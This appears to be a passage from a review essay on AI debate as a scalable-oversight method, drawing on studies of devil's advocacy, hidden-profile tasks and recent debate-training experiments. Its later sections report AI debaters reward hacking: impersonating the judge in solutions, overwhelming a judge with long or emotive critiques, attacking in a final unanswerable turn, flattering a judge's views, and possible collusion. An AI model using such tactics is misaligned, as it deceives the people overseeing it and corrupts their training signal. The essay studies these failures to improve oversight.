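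These averages are not probabilities, because 0 on Carro and colleagues' scale meant "not at all confident", whereas a person guessing between two answers has a 50% chance of being right. A confidence of 68 and an accuracy of 58% therefore do not prove that someone is overconfident. But the ratings did help to identify more reliable verdicts. In a pooled sample of people who had read a debate, accuracy was 61.3% for all verdicts and 75.0% for the 27.6% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85. An organisation could accept those verdicts and send the rest to specialists, but a quarter of the verdicts it accepted would still be wrong.

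The caution of the United Way planners in the management experiments suggested that two opposing advisers would push a judge's confidence towards 50%. The results support only a weaker version of that prediction. People were less confident after debate than after consultancy, but more confident than at the start. Because the experimenters assigned the consultants their sides, the comparison does not show whether debate would improve calibration over an adviser that chooses its own answer.

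### Why some judges are overconfident

The judges in Khan's experiment may have been underconfident because they had more practice and an easier task. The researchers trained 30 people, kept the best 21, and gave them verified quotations. People tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, and the judges in Rahman's and Carro's studies were right much less often than Khan's. An organisation therefore cannot assume that debate makes its judges too cautious or too sure, and has to measure their calibration on tasks of similar difficulty.

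Incentives affect confidence too. In their second experiment, Parrish and colleagues let judges abstain and at first set the payments so that abstaining was worthwhile below about 60% confidence. Under these payments, judges who saw the arguments were confidently wrong more often than judges who did not. In a survey, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive or thought their job was to pick an answer. The researchers then raised the threshold to 75% and assured judges that abstaining often would not lose them the work.

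After that change, judges who read the opening arguments abstained on 26.1% of questions instead of 6.8%. Wrong answers fell from 20.4% to 13.3%, and right answers from 72.8% to 60.6%. If the questions were equally hard in both rounds, the answers that judges now withheld would have been right about 63% of the time. Withholding them was sensible because the new payments made answering worthwhile only if the judge was at least 75% sure. A supervisor whose employer expects a firm decision on every case has an incentive to decide even when unsure.

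Judges also need to learn when they were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested 128 people without giving them feedback on their answers. Their assistants had a helpful, mixed or unhelpful record. Participants noticed that the helpful assistant was wrong less often, but all three assistants were highly persuasive at the end, and their records had no detectable effect on how persuasive they were. A comparison with a related experiment indicated that the record mattered more when people got feedback. Across the survey questions, accuracy averaged 49% and confidence 64%.

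Judges get little feedback in real oversight, because nobody yet knows the right answers to the questions that most need a judge. An organisation can make up for this by mixing in some questions whose answers it already knows and telling judges afterwards how they did. If a judge is right on 70% of the known cases where they report 90% confidence, the organisation should treat that judge's 90% confidence as roughly 70% on similar unknown cases.

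### Why approval is a poor measure of a protocol

A judge normally rates a session before anyone knows whether the verdict was right. The rating can reflect how clear, polite or agreeable the advisers were, but it can reflect their accuracy only as far as the judge can detect it. This is a particular problem when an adviser supports a mistake the judge has already made, because the judge may notice nothing wrong. In Rahman's experiment, consultants defended a judge's wrong initial answer in 90 sessions, and the judge ended with the right answer in only 19% of them.

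Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people prefer accurate assistants. They gave the same AI model different instructions. One version had to put accuracy before agreement, another had to agree with users even at the expense of the facts, and a third had no special instructions. When simulated users repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most agreeable version 8.7%.

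Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss public policy with one of the versions, and 198 others get feedback from one on emails they had written. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. The researchers measured accuracy in separate tests, and the policy questions had no agreed answers, so these users were not knowingly rejecting correct information. They may have disliked the accurate version's manner. But an organisation that chose an assistant by these ratings would have chosen one that gave up correct answers more easily.

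People choosing an oversight protocol could make the same mistake. Judging by increased confidence in Carro's experiment, they would have picked consultancy, and judging by acceptance in the 1989 management study, they would have picked consensus. In both cases, the procedure that scored lower on that measure led to better decisions. Approval doesn't reliably indicate a bad procedure either, since the business-game teams liked dialectical inquiry and Schwenk's readers liked the critique that made them less dependent on an expert.

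A better evaluation would record each outcome separately. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, did this across 50 prediction tasks, measuring accuracy, reliance on the advice, opinions of the AI systems and changes in confidence. One measure was how often people's final answers were correct when they had initially disagreed with the AI. This measure would suit debate because it focuses on cases where advice can correct or mislead a judge.

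Satisfaction still matters because it affects whether people keep using a protocol. Supervisors who find debates unpleasant may skim them or stop asking for them, even if the protocol is accurate. But first reactions may not last. The managers in the 1989 study came to like the procedures better with practice, so an organisation should let its judges try a protocol several times before giving much weight to their complaints.

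## Assigned and sincere disagreement

A devil's advocate is assigned to object to a plan, while an authentic dissenter objects because they think the plan is wrong. In most management experiments, researchers assigned critics their role, and researchers usually assign AI debaters their sides too. Psychologists who compared the two kinds of dissent mostly found that authentic dissent does more to make people weigh both sides and look for contrary evidence. AI models are also more persuasive when they defend positions they already favour, but this helps a judge only if those positions are true.

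### The same words with a different motive

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran two experiments that kept the dissenter's words the same and changed only the apparent reason for them. Nemeth describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a low award, under $150,000. The experimenters had written all the messages in advance, so each participant seemed to have two colleagues who agreed and, in some groups, a third who wanted a high award. Some participants thought this was the third person's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

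The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an apparently sincere dissenter wrote more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more in defence of their initial view, even though a devil's advocate is meant to make people question it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate's own opinion matters. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed dissenting comments from a script. In three conditions the accomplice was a devil's advocate whose own opinion was unknown, contrary to the script or in agreement with it. In the fourth, the accomplice held the scripted opinion and had not been asked to argue for it. Participants went on to propose more and better solutions only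 in the fourth condition. A devil's advocate known to agree with the script did no better than one known to disagree with it.

The "authentic" dissenters in these experiments also read from scripts, and their text was the same as the assigned dissenters', so the benefit came from what participants believed about the dissenter. The experiments also measured participants' thoughts and solutions, whereas the judge of an AI debate needs to reach a correct verdict. An assigned critic can be worse than a sincere one but still better than none, and the critiques that helped readers in Schwenk's experiments were assigned.

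### Looking for evidence and giving up a losing plan

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied sincere disagreement by putting 201 employees and managers into 67 groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers then examined whether the groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they favoured.

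Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent this one-sided search. Confidence explained an important part of the effect, presumably because people who all agree feel sure of themselves and see little reason to check. The result, which came from working adults and sincere dissenters, supports Nemeth's. However, a more balanced search does not guarantee a better decision.

*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or put more into it, under the same combination of conditions. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives, then made a series of decisions in groups of three. Escalation fell in groups that had both mixed preferences and a devil's advocate. This complicates the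 case against assigned dissent, because the role seems to have added something to real disagreement. It may have made the member who already had doubts feel free to press them.

But reducing escalation can also increase losses. Suppose a hospital has spent $300,000 on scheduling software that will be worth $400,000 when finished, and finishing it costs another $200,000. The hospital will lose $100,000 if it continues and $300,000 if it stops. A critic who persuades it to stop reduces escalation but increases the loss by $200,000.

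### Facts that only one member knows

Group discussion should be most useful when each member knows something that the others don't. Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, in which the best option becomes visible only when members pool what each of them alone knows. In the version by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, three students chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Each candidate had ten attributes, but each student saw only six of them:

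| Candidate | On one student's sheet | On all three sheets together |
|---|---|---|
| C (the best) | 3 advantages, 3 disadvantages | 7 advantages, 3 disadvantages |
| A, B and D (each) | 4 advantages, 2 disadvantages | 4 advantages, 6 disadvantages |

All three students knew the same four advantages of A, B and D, while the disadvantages were spread among them. In pretests, 87% of people who saw all the information chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw a single sheet.

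Discussion can fail to solve the problem because facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up. If each student has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the chance that a fact known to all three comes up is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, compared with 40% for a fact known to only one. The rates in the experiment were 79% and 55%. People also repeated facts more often when the facts supported their favourite. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on the same problem in AI groups, cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups discussed shared information far more than unique information and found the best option less often than groups with full information.

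The researchers asked each student for a preference before the discussion and used the answers to form 135 groups:

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and nobody favoured C | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured C | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |

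Disagreement improved groups' decisions even when every member started out favoring a wrong option. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for unanimous groups. While arguing about A, B and D, they also said more about C, the correct option, and this statistically accounted for their better decisions. In one unanimous group, the members compared preferences, found that they agreed, and stopped without exchanging any information.

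The difference between 7% and 26% is only just significant (p = .044). The 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus that introduced the task had found no such benefit, although most of its groups did not have the intended mix of preferences. The larger gain came from having one member who favoured the right candidate. However, the researchers had to wait for students who happened to prefer C, and those students may have been better at the task, so that comparison is less secure than it looks.

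Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, later tested devil's advocacy in teams with this kind of task. These teams made better decisions than teams that discussed freely, but had more affective conflict (personal friction). Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to see from what each member knows. An assigned critic can therefore help bring out scattered facts. The experiment compared devil's advocacy only with free discussion, so it doesn't show how close an assigned critic comes to a real dissenter.

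Training is a less promising substitute. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, taught groups about the bias towards either shared facts or initial preferences, using exercises that let members experience it. The trained groups discussed more information but decided no better. Real dissent improved decisions in groups without training. Klocke also found that decision quality was related to how individual members handled the information, but not to how the group exchanged it. That is mildly encouraging for a lone judge, who must evaluate what the debaters write without a group.

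Groups of AI agents, like groups of people, can fail to pool facts that only some members know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave 65 hidden-profile tasks to groups of agents running on 15 models. The groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a fact once somebody had mentioned it, but they rarely considered that others might have unshared facts. On three of the tasks, groups of people were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and groups of GPT-4.1 agents 23.3%, although with full information the agents did better than people (73.3% against 60.4%).

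Copies of one model that read the same facts will tend to start with the same preference, and human groups did worst when their members started that way. Assigning sides prevents the copies from all arguing for the same answer. If the correct answer is one of the two under debate, one debater has to look for facts that support it, as the student who supported candidate C did. But that student sincerely preferred C, and a debater assigned the correct answer may not favour it.

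### What AI debaters already favour

An AI model can defend a false answer without lying if it believes the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that researchers running earlier debate experiments had ignored this possibility. Those researchers measured accuracy as if the debater with the false answer were the dishonest one, but that debater might have given the same answer if asked the question directly.

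The researchers used questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas, so that the two sides would differ only in which one a model believed. They asked four models 300 questions, five times each, and then asked reworded versions. They kept the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same after rewording, and treated that answer as the model's belief. Every pair of models then debated each question from both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

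All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they already favoured, in both debate and consultancy. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it preferred those that went against the model's belief, rating them clearer and more relevant. They also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one does not hold may take more elaborate work, as lying does for people, but they say it is unclear whether that comparison applies to AI models.

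They take the persuasion result as support for the central claim of AI debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. If all four models favour the same side of a dilemma, the sincere debater is always on that side, and a judge that shares the opinion will choose it however well anyone argues. The judge tended to pick the same side of a question whichever models were debating, with 84.5% agreement across its verdicts, and the researchers think its prior beliefs played a substantial role. A cleaner test would have two equally able models argue for the same side when only one of them favours it. If the one that favours it wins more often, the advantage comes from the arguments.

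### When conviction points the wrong way

Suppose the persuasive advantage is real. A debater with the false answer will then usually argue worse, provided that the model knows the answer is false. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the model favours the true answer, and *w* the probability that the judge picks whichever side the model favours. If nothing else influences the judge, judge accuracy is

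*q*·*w* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*).

When *w* is 0.7 and the model favours the true answer 90% of the time, the supervisor is right 66% of the time. If the model favours the true answer only 30% of the time, the supervisor's accuracy is 42%, which is worse than guessing. In the first case, the supervisor would do better to ask the model for its opinion, which would be right 90% of the time. An advantage for sincere arguments is therefore most useful when the model tends to know the truth but might not report it if asked.

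Real debates also contain evidence, which can help a judge even if the debater presenting it is insincere. Debate helped people in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, even though one copy of the model always argued against whatever view the model held.

Using copies has the advantage that neither debater is more able than the other. In the 2025 study the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, won more than 70% of its debates, so a strong debater with a false answer could well beat a weaker one with the truth. But copies also share errors. If two models are each wrong on a share *e* of questions, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong on a share

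*e*² + *r*·*e*(1 − *e*).

The table shows what this means when each model is wrong 20% of the time:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second could sincerely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Copies will not reach a correlation of 1, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but they are probably much closer to it than models from different developers. When both copies hold the same false view, neither will defend the truth unless it is assigned to, and even then it can argue only from what it knows. Suppose a regulator withdrew a drug after the model's training ended, and two copies debate whether doctors may still prescribe it. The copy assigned to argue no can list the drug's side effects, but neither copy knows about the withdrawal, so the judge will probably hear a better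 case for the wrong answer.

Copies of a model can also stop disagreeing. Carro and colleagues feared that two debaters trained to be truthful would drift towards one position and express it in different words, so they made each debater keep to a general view of the topic. This rule keeps the dispute going, but any fact that neither debater knows will still be missing from the debate.

An organisation with two different models can run each debate twice, swapping the models' sides the second time. If the same answer wins both times, the verdict does not depend on which model is the better debater. If the same model wins both times, the judge has learned which model is more persuasive but little about the question. Models trained on similar text may well share errors, and swapping sides does not remove those.

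### Critics who are free to agree

A free critic's choice to object or accept gives the judge evidence about an answer, in addition to any argument the critic makes. Suppose 30% of a system's answers are wrong, and a free critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It will object to 31% of all answers, and 77% of those will be wrong. Of the answers it accepts, about 9% will be wrong. An assigned critic objects to every answer, so after its objection the chance of an error is still 30% until the judge has examined its argument.

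The free critics that Elasky and colleagues tested helped only some judges, and freedom does not guarantee that a critic is sincere. In a 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, models chose their side before some debates and consultancies, after reading a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with their own. They often switched to the side that would suit the judge, but rarely departed from their earlier answers when they had no such description. A critic that knows what its judge thinks may therefore agree or object to please the judge, in which case the calculation above no longer applies. A simple precaution is to keep the judge's opinion from the critic, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 experiment.

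A critic that is free to agree will accept a wrong answer if it shares the proposer's error, and the judge then receives no objection. One way to get both a sincere opinion and a guaranteed objection is to ask the critic privately how likely the answer is to be right, and then require it to write the strongest objection it can. The judge would receive the estimate and the objection separately. The experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues is a distant precedent, since its mixed groups with a devil's advocate also combined real opinions with an assigned role. No known experiment has tested this arrangement with AI critics.

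### What a judge can tell from the text

Nemeth gives several reasons why authentic dissent works better than assigned dissent. A sincere dissenter shows courage by risking colleagues' dislike. People also engage with someone whose mind they might change, which isn't possible with someone playing a part. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth adds that a majority gets its power from unanimity, so a single challenger frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

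All of this depends on motives and social credibility, so little of it applies to someone who reads an AI debate alone. The debaters risk nothing by being unpopular, the judge has no need to win them over, and there is no majority to resist. The hidden-profile results depend less on credibility, because disagreement in those studies changed what people said, and a transcript can contain the extra facts regardless of who wrote it or why. The finding that disagreement brings out more information is therefore the most likely to apply to AI debate, much more so than Nemeth's finding that the same words work better from a sincere dissenter.

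The sincere and assigned dissenters in Nemeth's experiments used identical text, so a judge could not have told them apart by reading it. AI debaters do write differently when they argue against their own view, but their insincere arguments seemed clearer and better supported, which could mislead a judge. Carro and colleagues propose telling human judges about this pattern. It would be a weak guide in a single debate, because the two sides differ in many other ways, and a judge who marked down clear, well-supported arguments would often mark down the correct side.

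A supervisor can learn more by asking the model the question outside the debate, several times and in different words, as the researchers did. A stable answer shows how the model answers when it has no side to defend. It does not prove that the model is honest, since a model could give the same false answer every time. The researchers call their method relatively weak.

Researchers could easily test, without deceiving anyone, whether people respond to an AI system's sincerity at all. They could ask an AI critic to choose a side, then toss a coin to assign one, and keep only the cases where the two match. They could truthfully tell half of the judges that the critic chose its side and the other half that a coin decided it, and show both groups the same text. If the groups think about the question differently or reach different verdicts, the label matters as it did for Nemeth's participants.

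## Debaters trained to win

The critics in the management experiments, whether sincere or assigned, followed a script or a short instruction. AI debaters can learn over thousands of attempts what persuades one particular reader. The critics in those experiments had no such practice, and this is the largest difference between the two literatures. In the most advanced experiment so far, training with a critic kept an AI judge reliable for much longer than training without one, and the trained model solved slightly more problems. But the critics also learned to win by means other than good criticism, and the researchers had to limit how much the critics could write.

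### How debate training works

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published that experiment in August 2026 as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. Their training loop works as follows:

1. The model receives a mathematics problem and, as proposer, writes a solution. It reasons privately first, and only the finished solution is visible to the others.
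2. The same model, with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six verdicts favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
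5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that better-rewarded solutions and critiques become more likely, and the loop starts again.

The two rewards always add up to 1, so one side can gain only what the other loses. A critic that endorses a solution helps the judge to approve it and earns almost nothing. By default, the researchers told the critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to argue against every solution. Although it was free to agree, training had made it close to an assigned devil's advocate, so the judge could learn very little from the mere fact that it objected.

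When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but during training it came to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. In a management experiment, an instruction largely determines what a critic does, but over many rounds of training the reward matters more.

After training, the developers keep only the proposer's first solution. In their blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, as long as its pressure improves the solutions. They note that debate works only if both sides are trying to win. Two systems that share a hidden aim could collude to fool the judge, so Kenton and colleagues recommend starting with models that are not yet misaligned enough to do so.

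### Random slips and systematic errors

Some errors by a judge do much more damage in training than others. Suppose a judge approves right answers with probability *a* and wrong answers with probability *b*. On average, giving a right answer instead of a wrong one earns the proposer an extra

*a* − *b*.

If the judge reverses its verdict at random 20% of the time, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, so a right answer still earns 0.6 more than a wrong one. If it reverses a share *e* of its verdicts at random, the advantage is 1 − 2*e*, which is positive as long as the judge does better than a coin toss. Training uses many thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel out and mainly slow the learning.

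Suppose a second judge makes no random errors but approves any solution containing the sentence "a different method gives the same result". If only 10% of solutions are wrong and contain that sentence, this judge is right 90% of the time and looks better than the first. But once the model happens to write the sentence and gets a reward, it will write it more often. When every solution contains it, *a* and *b* are both 1, and a right answer gets no more reward than a wrong one.

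Such tricks also carry over easily from one problem to the next. Kenton and colleagues repeated their training on a fifth of the problems. Training on rewards based on the true answers then transferred much less well to new problems, while training on the judge's rewards transferred only slightly less well. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific.

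Asking the judge eight times reduces random errors but not systematic ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of AI judges, found that when a single model from the Qwen3 family voted repeatedly, the correlation between its errors on one benchmark was between 0.94 and 0.97. At 0.95, eight votes are worth about as much as one independent vote (8/(1 + 7 × 0.95) ≈ 1.05). Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent, at least when all the judges had the same prompt.

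People make systematic errors too. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. In a workshop paper, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris and colleagues give anchoring, in which an early number skews later estimates, as one example, and warn that these biases enter the feedback that trains AI systems.

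Voudouris, Witte and Akata applied this concern to debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the three argued that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, that diverse juries might reduce this risk, and that what matters is a judge's performance on the worst claims a debater can steer it towards, rather than its average performance.

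The earlier example of an argument that rests on 1,024 basic claims shows that a judge can be very accurate on average and still fail in the worst case. Suppose all the claims are true, and the judge has a 1% chance of being wrong about each, independently of the others. The chance of being right about all 1,024 is 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or roughly 1 in 30,000. The judge would usually reject about ten of the true claims, and a dishonest critic that has learned to recognise them needs to dispute only one to win.

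*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) looks for a debate protocol that can withstand systematic errors by the judge. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions and that nobody knows which ones. It lets the critic change some of the judge's answers, so the proposer needs a case that holds up even if the errors fall in the worst places. In practice, however, *ε* depends on which questions come up, and a judge who errs on 1% of ordinary questions may err on far more of the questions that trained debaters choose to raise.

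### What training did to the judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new AI system might overtake the older one that supervises it.

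In the baseline, the judge read the solution without a critique. A third version replaced the judge with the true answers, to show roughly what training could achieve with a perfect judge. In the other two, the researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

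Here *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth. Suppose a judge approves 54 of 60 right solutions and 24 of 40 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.35. If the model becomes more persuasive and the judge approves 59 of the right solutions and 38 of the wrong ones, accuracy falls only from 70% to 61%, but the coefficient falls to 0.10. The coefficient therefore shows more clearly than accuracy that a judge has started to approve nearly everything.

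In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. The proposer had begun to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

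With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not start impersonating anyone. Its accuracy rose and then levelled off instead of falling. There was some earlier evidence for this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Training raised a lone consultant's success in convincing the judge from 36% to 52%. The researchers saw signs that some of the gain came from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, and they thought an opponent would discourage this.

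### How much of the gap debate closed

The peak accuracies on held-out problems were close together:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone (baseline) | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (debate) | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

True answers beat the baseline by 4.7 points and debate beat it by 2.1, so debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

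of the gap. This percentage is much less certain than the three accuracies, because it divides one small difference by another. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and the other two figures stayed the same, debate would have recovered only about 23%. The figure for true answers also comes from a single training run, compared with three for the baseline and four for debate. Kenton and colleagues add that their statistics treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

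The judge's steadier accuracy with debate is more important than the difference in peak accuracy. Comparing peaks assumes that developers know when to stop training, but the researchers could find each peak only because they had the true answers. Stopping late did little harm with debate, whereas on tasks without known answers, a developer using the baseline would see the reward rising and keep training while accuracy fell.

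Debate training was also slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Training the critic seems to have been necessary, since preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-*n* experiments, by contrast, optimising the critic added little, but those experiments did not train the model.

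### Critics that won by writing more

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's bias towards long texts, writing longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. This fits the calculation with *a* and *b*. When the judge rejects right and wrong solutions alike, both probabilities are close to 0, and the proposer again has nothing to gain from being right.

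The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critiques that went over. This kept the game balanced, but a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. The dispute about the software library, for example, took five turns to reach a fact that the judge could check. At 150 words the critic still used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models leads by default to players exploiting the judge, unless developers restrict them.

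A better judge would reduce the need for limits. The audit of AI judges measured how much meaningless padding sways the verdict, and the score was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. Some bias remains even in the stronger models, and training can teach debaters to exploit a small bias if it is consistent.

Something besides brevity also kept the critic's knowledge from reaching the judge. In a side experiment, the researchers used the true answers to train the critic alone. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic for the critic to learn from or too hard to change. Elasky and colleagues had found that a good critic is of limited use to a judge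 that does not check its objections, and this result suggests that training the critic may not solve that problem.

### Better answers from a misled judge

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a different outcome. The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With the weaker of two judges, accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but less than when the reward was based on the true answers. But the judge got worse because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

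The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for instance by insisting that it fell short of a complete proof. In the longer, four-turn version of the debate, the critic went last, and it learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics worked on the stronger judge, but more slowly.

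The proposer could improve even when the judge rejected most of its correct work, because the training algorithm compared each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem. If the judge approves only 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, for example, a right solution still earns 0.08 more on average. A critic that fools the judge is therefore less harmful than a proposer that does, up to the point where the judge rejects everything.

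The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B-A3B itself |
| Problems | Hard contest problems with room to improve | The harder part of MATH, a public set that the model could already largely solve |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or very roughly 570 words |
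| Judge during training | Stable for much longer than in the baseline | Rejected more correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. They think Wells and colleagues had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave it something to learn, which made the setting less realistic. Critique length may matter at least as much, since Kenton's critics overwhelmed the judge when they had no word limit. Speaking last cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton's main experiment. Nobody has varied these features one at a time.

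Wells and colleagues caution that their result comes from one random seed and that they put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline. They suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. Either change might remove these tactics, but the researchers do not know whether new ones would replace them.

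### When the judge is a person

Neither training experiment used human judges, who respond to more than the quality of an argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical style shifted the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

AI systems are already very persuasive without training against a particular judge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change the views of members of the British public on policy questions. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped to choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems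 still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Much of this advantage came from how much the AI systems wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. These limits weakened the stronger persuader, much as a word limit restrained the critic in Kenton's experiment.

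These conversations had one persuader and no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. The policy questions also had no correct answer, and some of the extra information may have given people good reasons to change their minds. Still, the experiment shows that people judging AI systems cannot assume they will be hard to persuade. A debate may be balanced only if the opponent is as persuasive as the first speaker.

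### What human practice can predict

The managers in Schweiger's 1989 study made better decisions as they gained practice with structured conflict. They argued and decided together, so the people who decided were learning too, and everyone gained from a better plan. In debate training, the judge stays fixed while the debaters learn, and the critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, rightly or wrongly. The managers' progress is therefore better evidence of what might happen if developers trained the judge as well than of what might happen if they trained only the debaters.

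The coached debaters in Hackenburg's experiment are a closer match, because they practised persuading others. Forty-three of them returned and spent about eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI system would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

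Even this is weak evidence about AI training, because the amounts of practice differ so much. The coached debaters had about 25 practice conversations each, with many different people. In a run of 100 training steps, Wells and colleagues ran 51,200 debates (512 per step), all in front of the same judge, at an estimated cost of $250.

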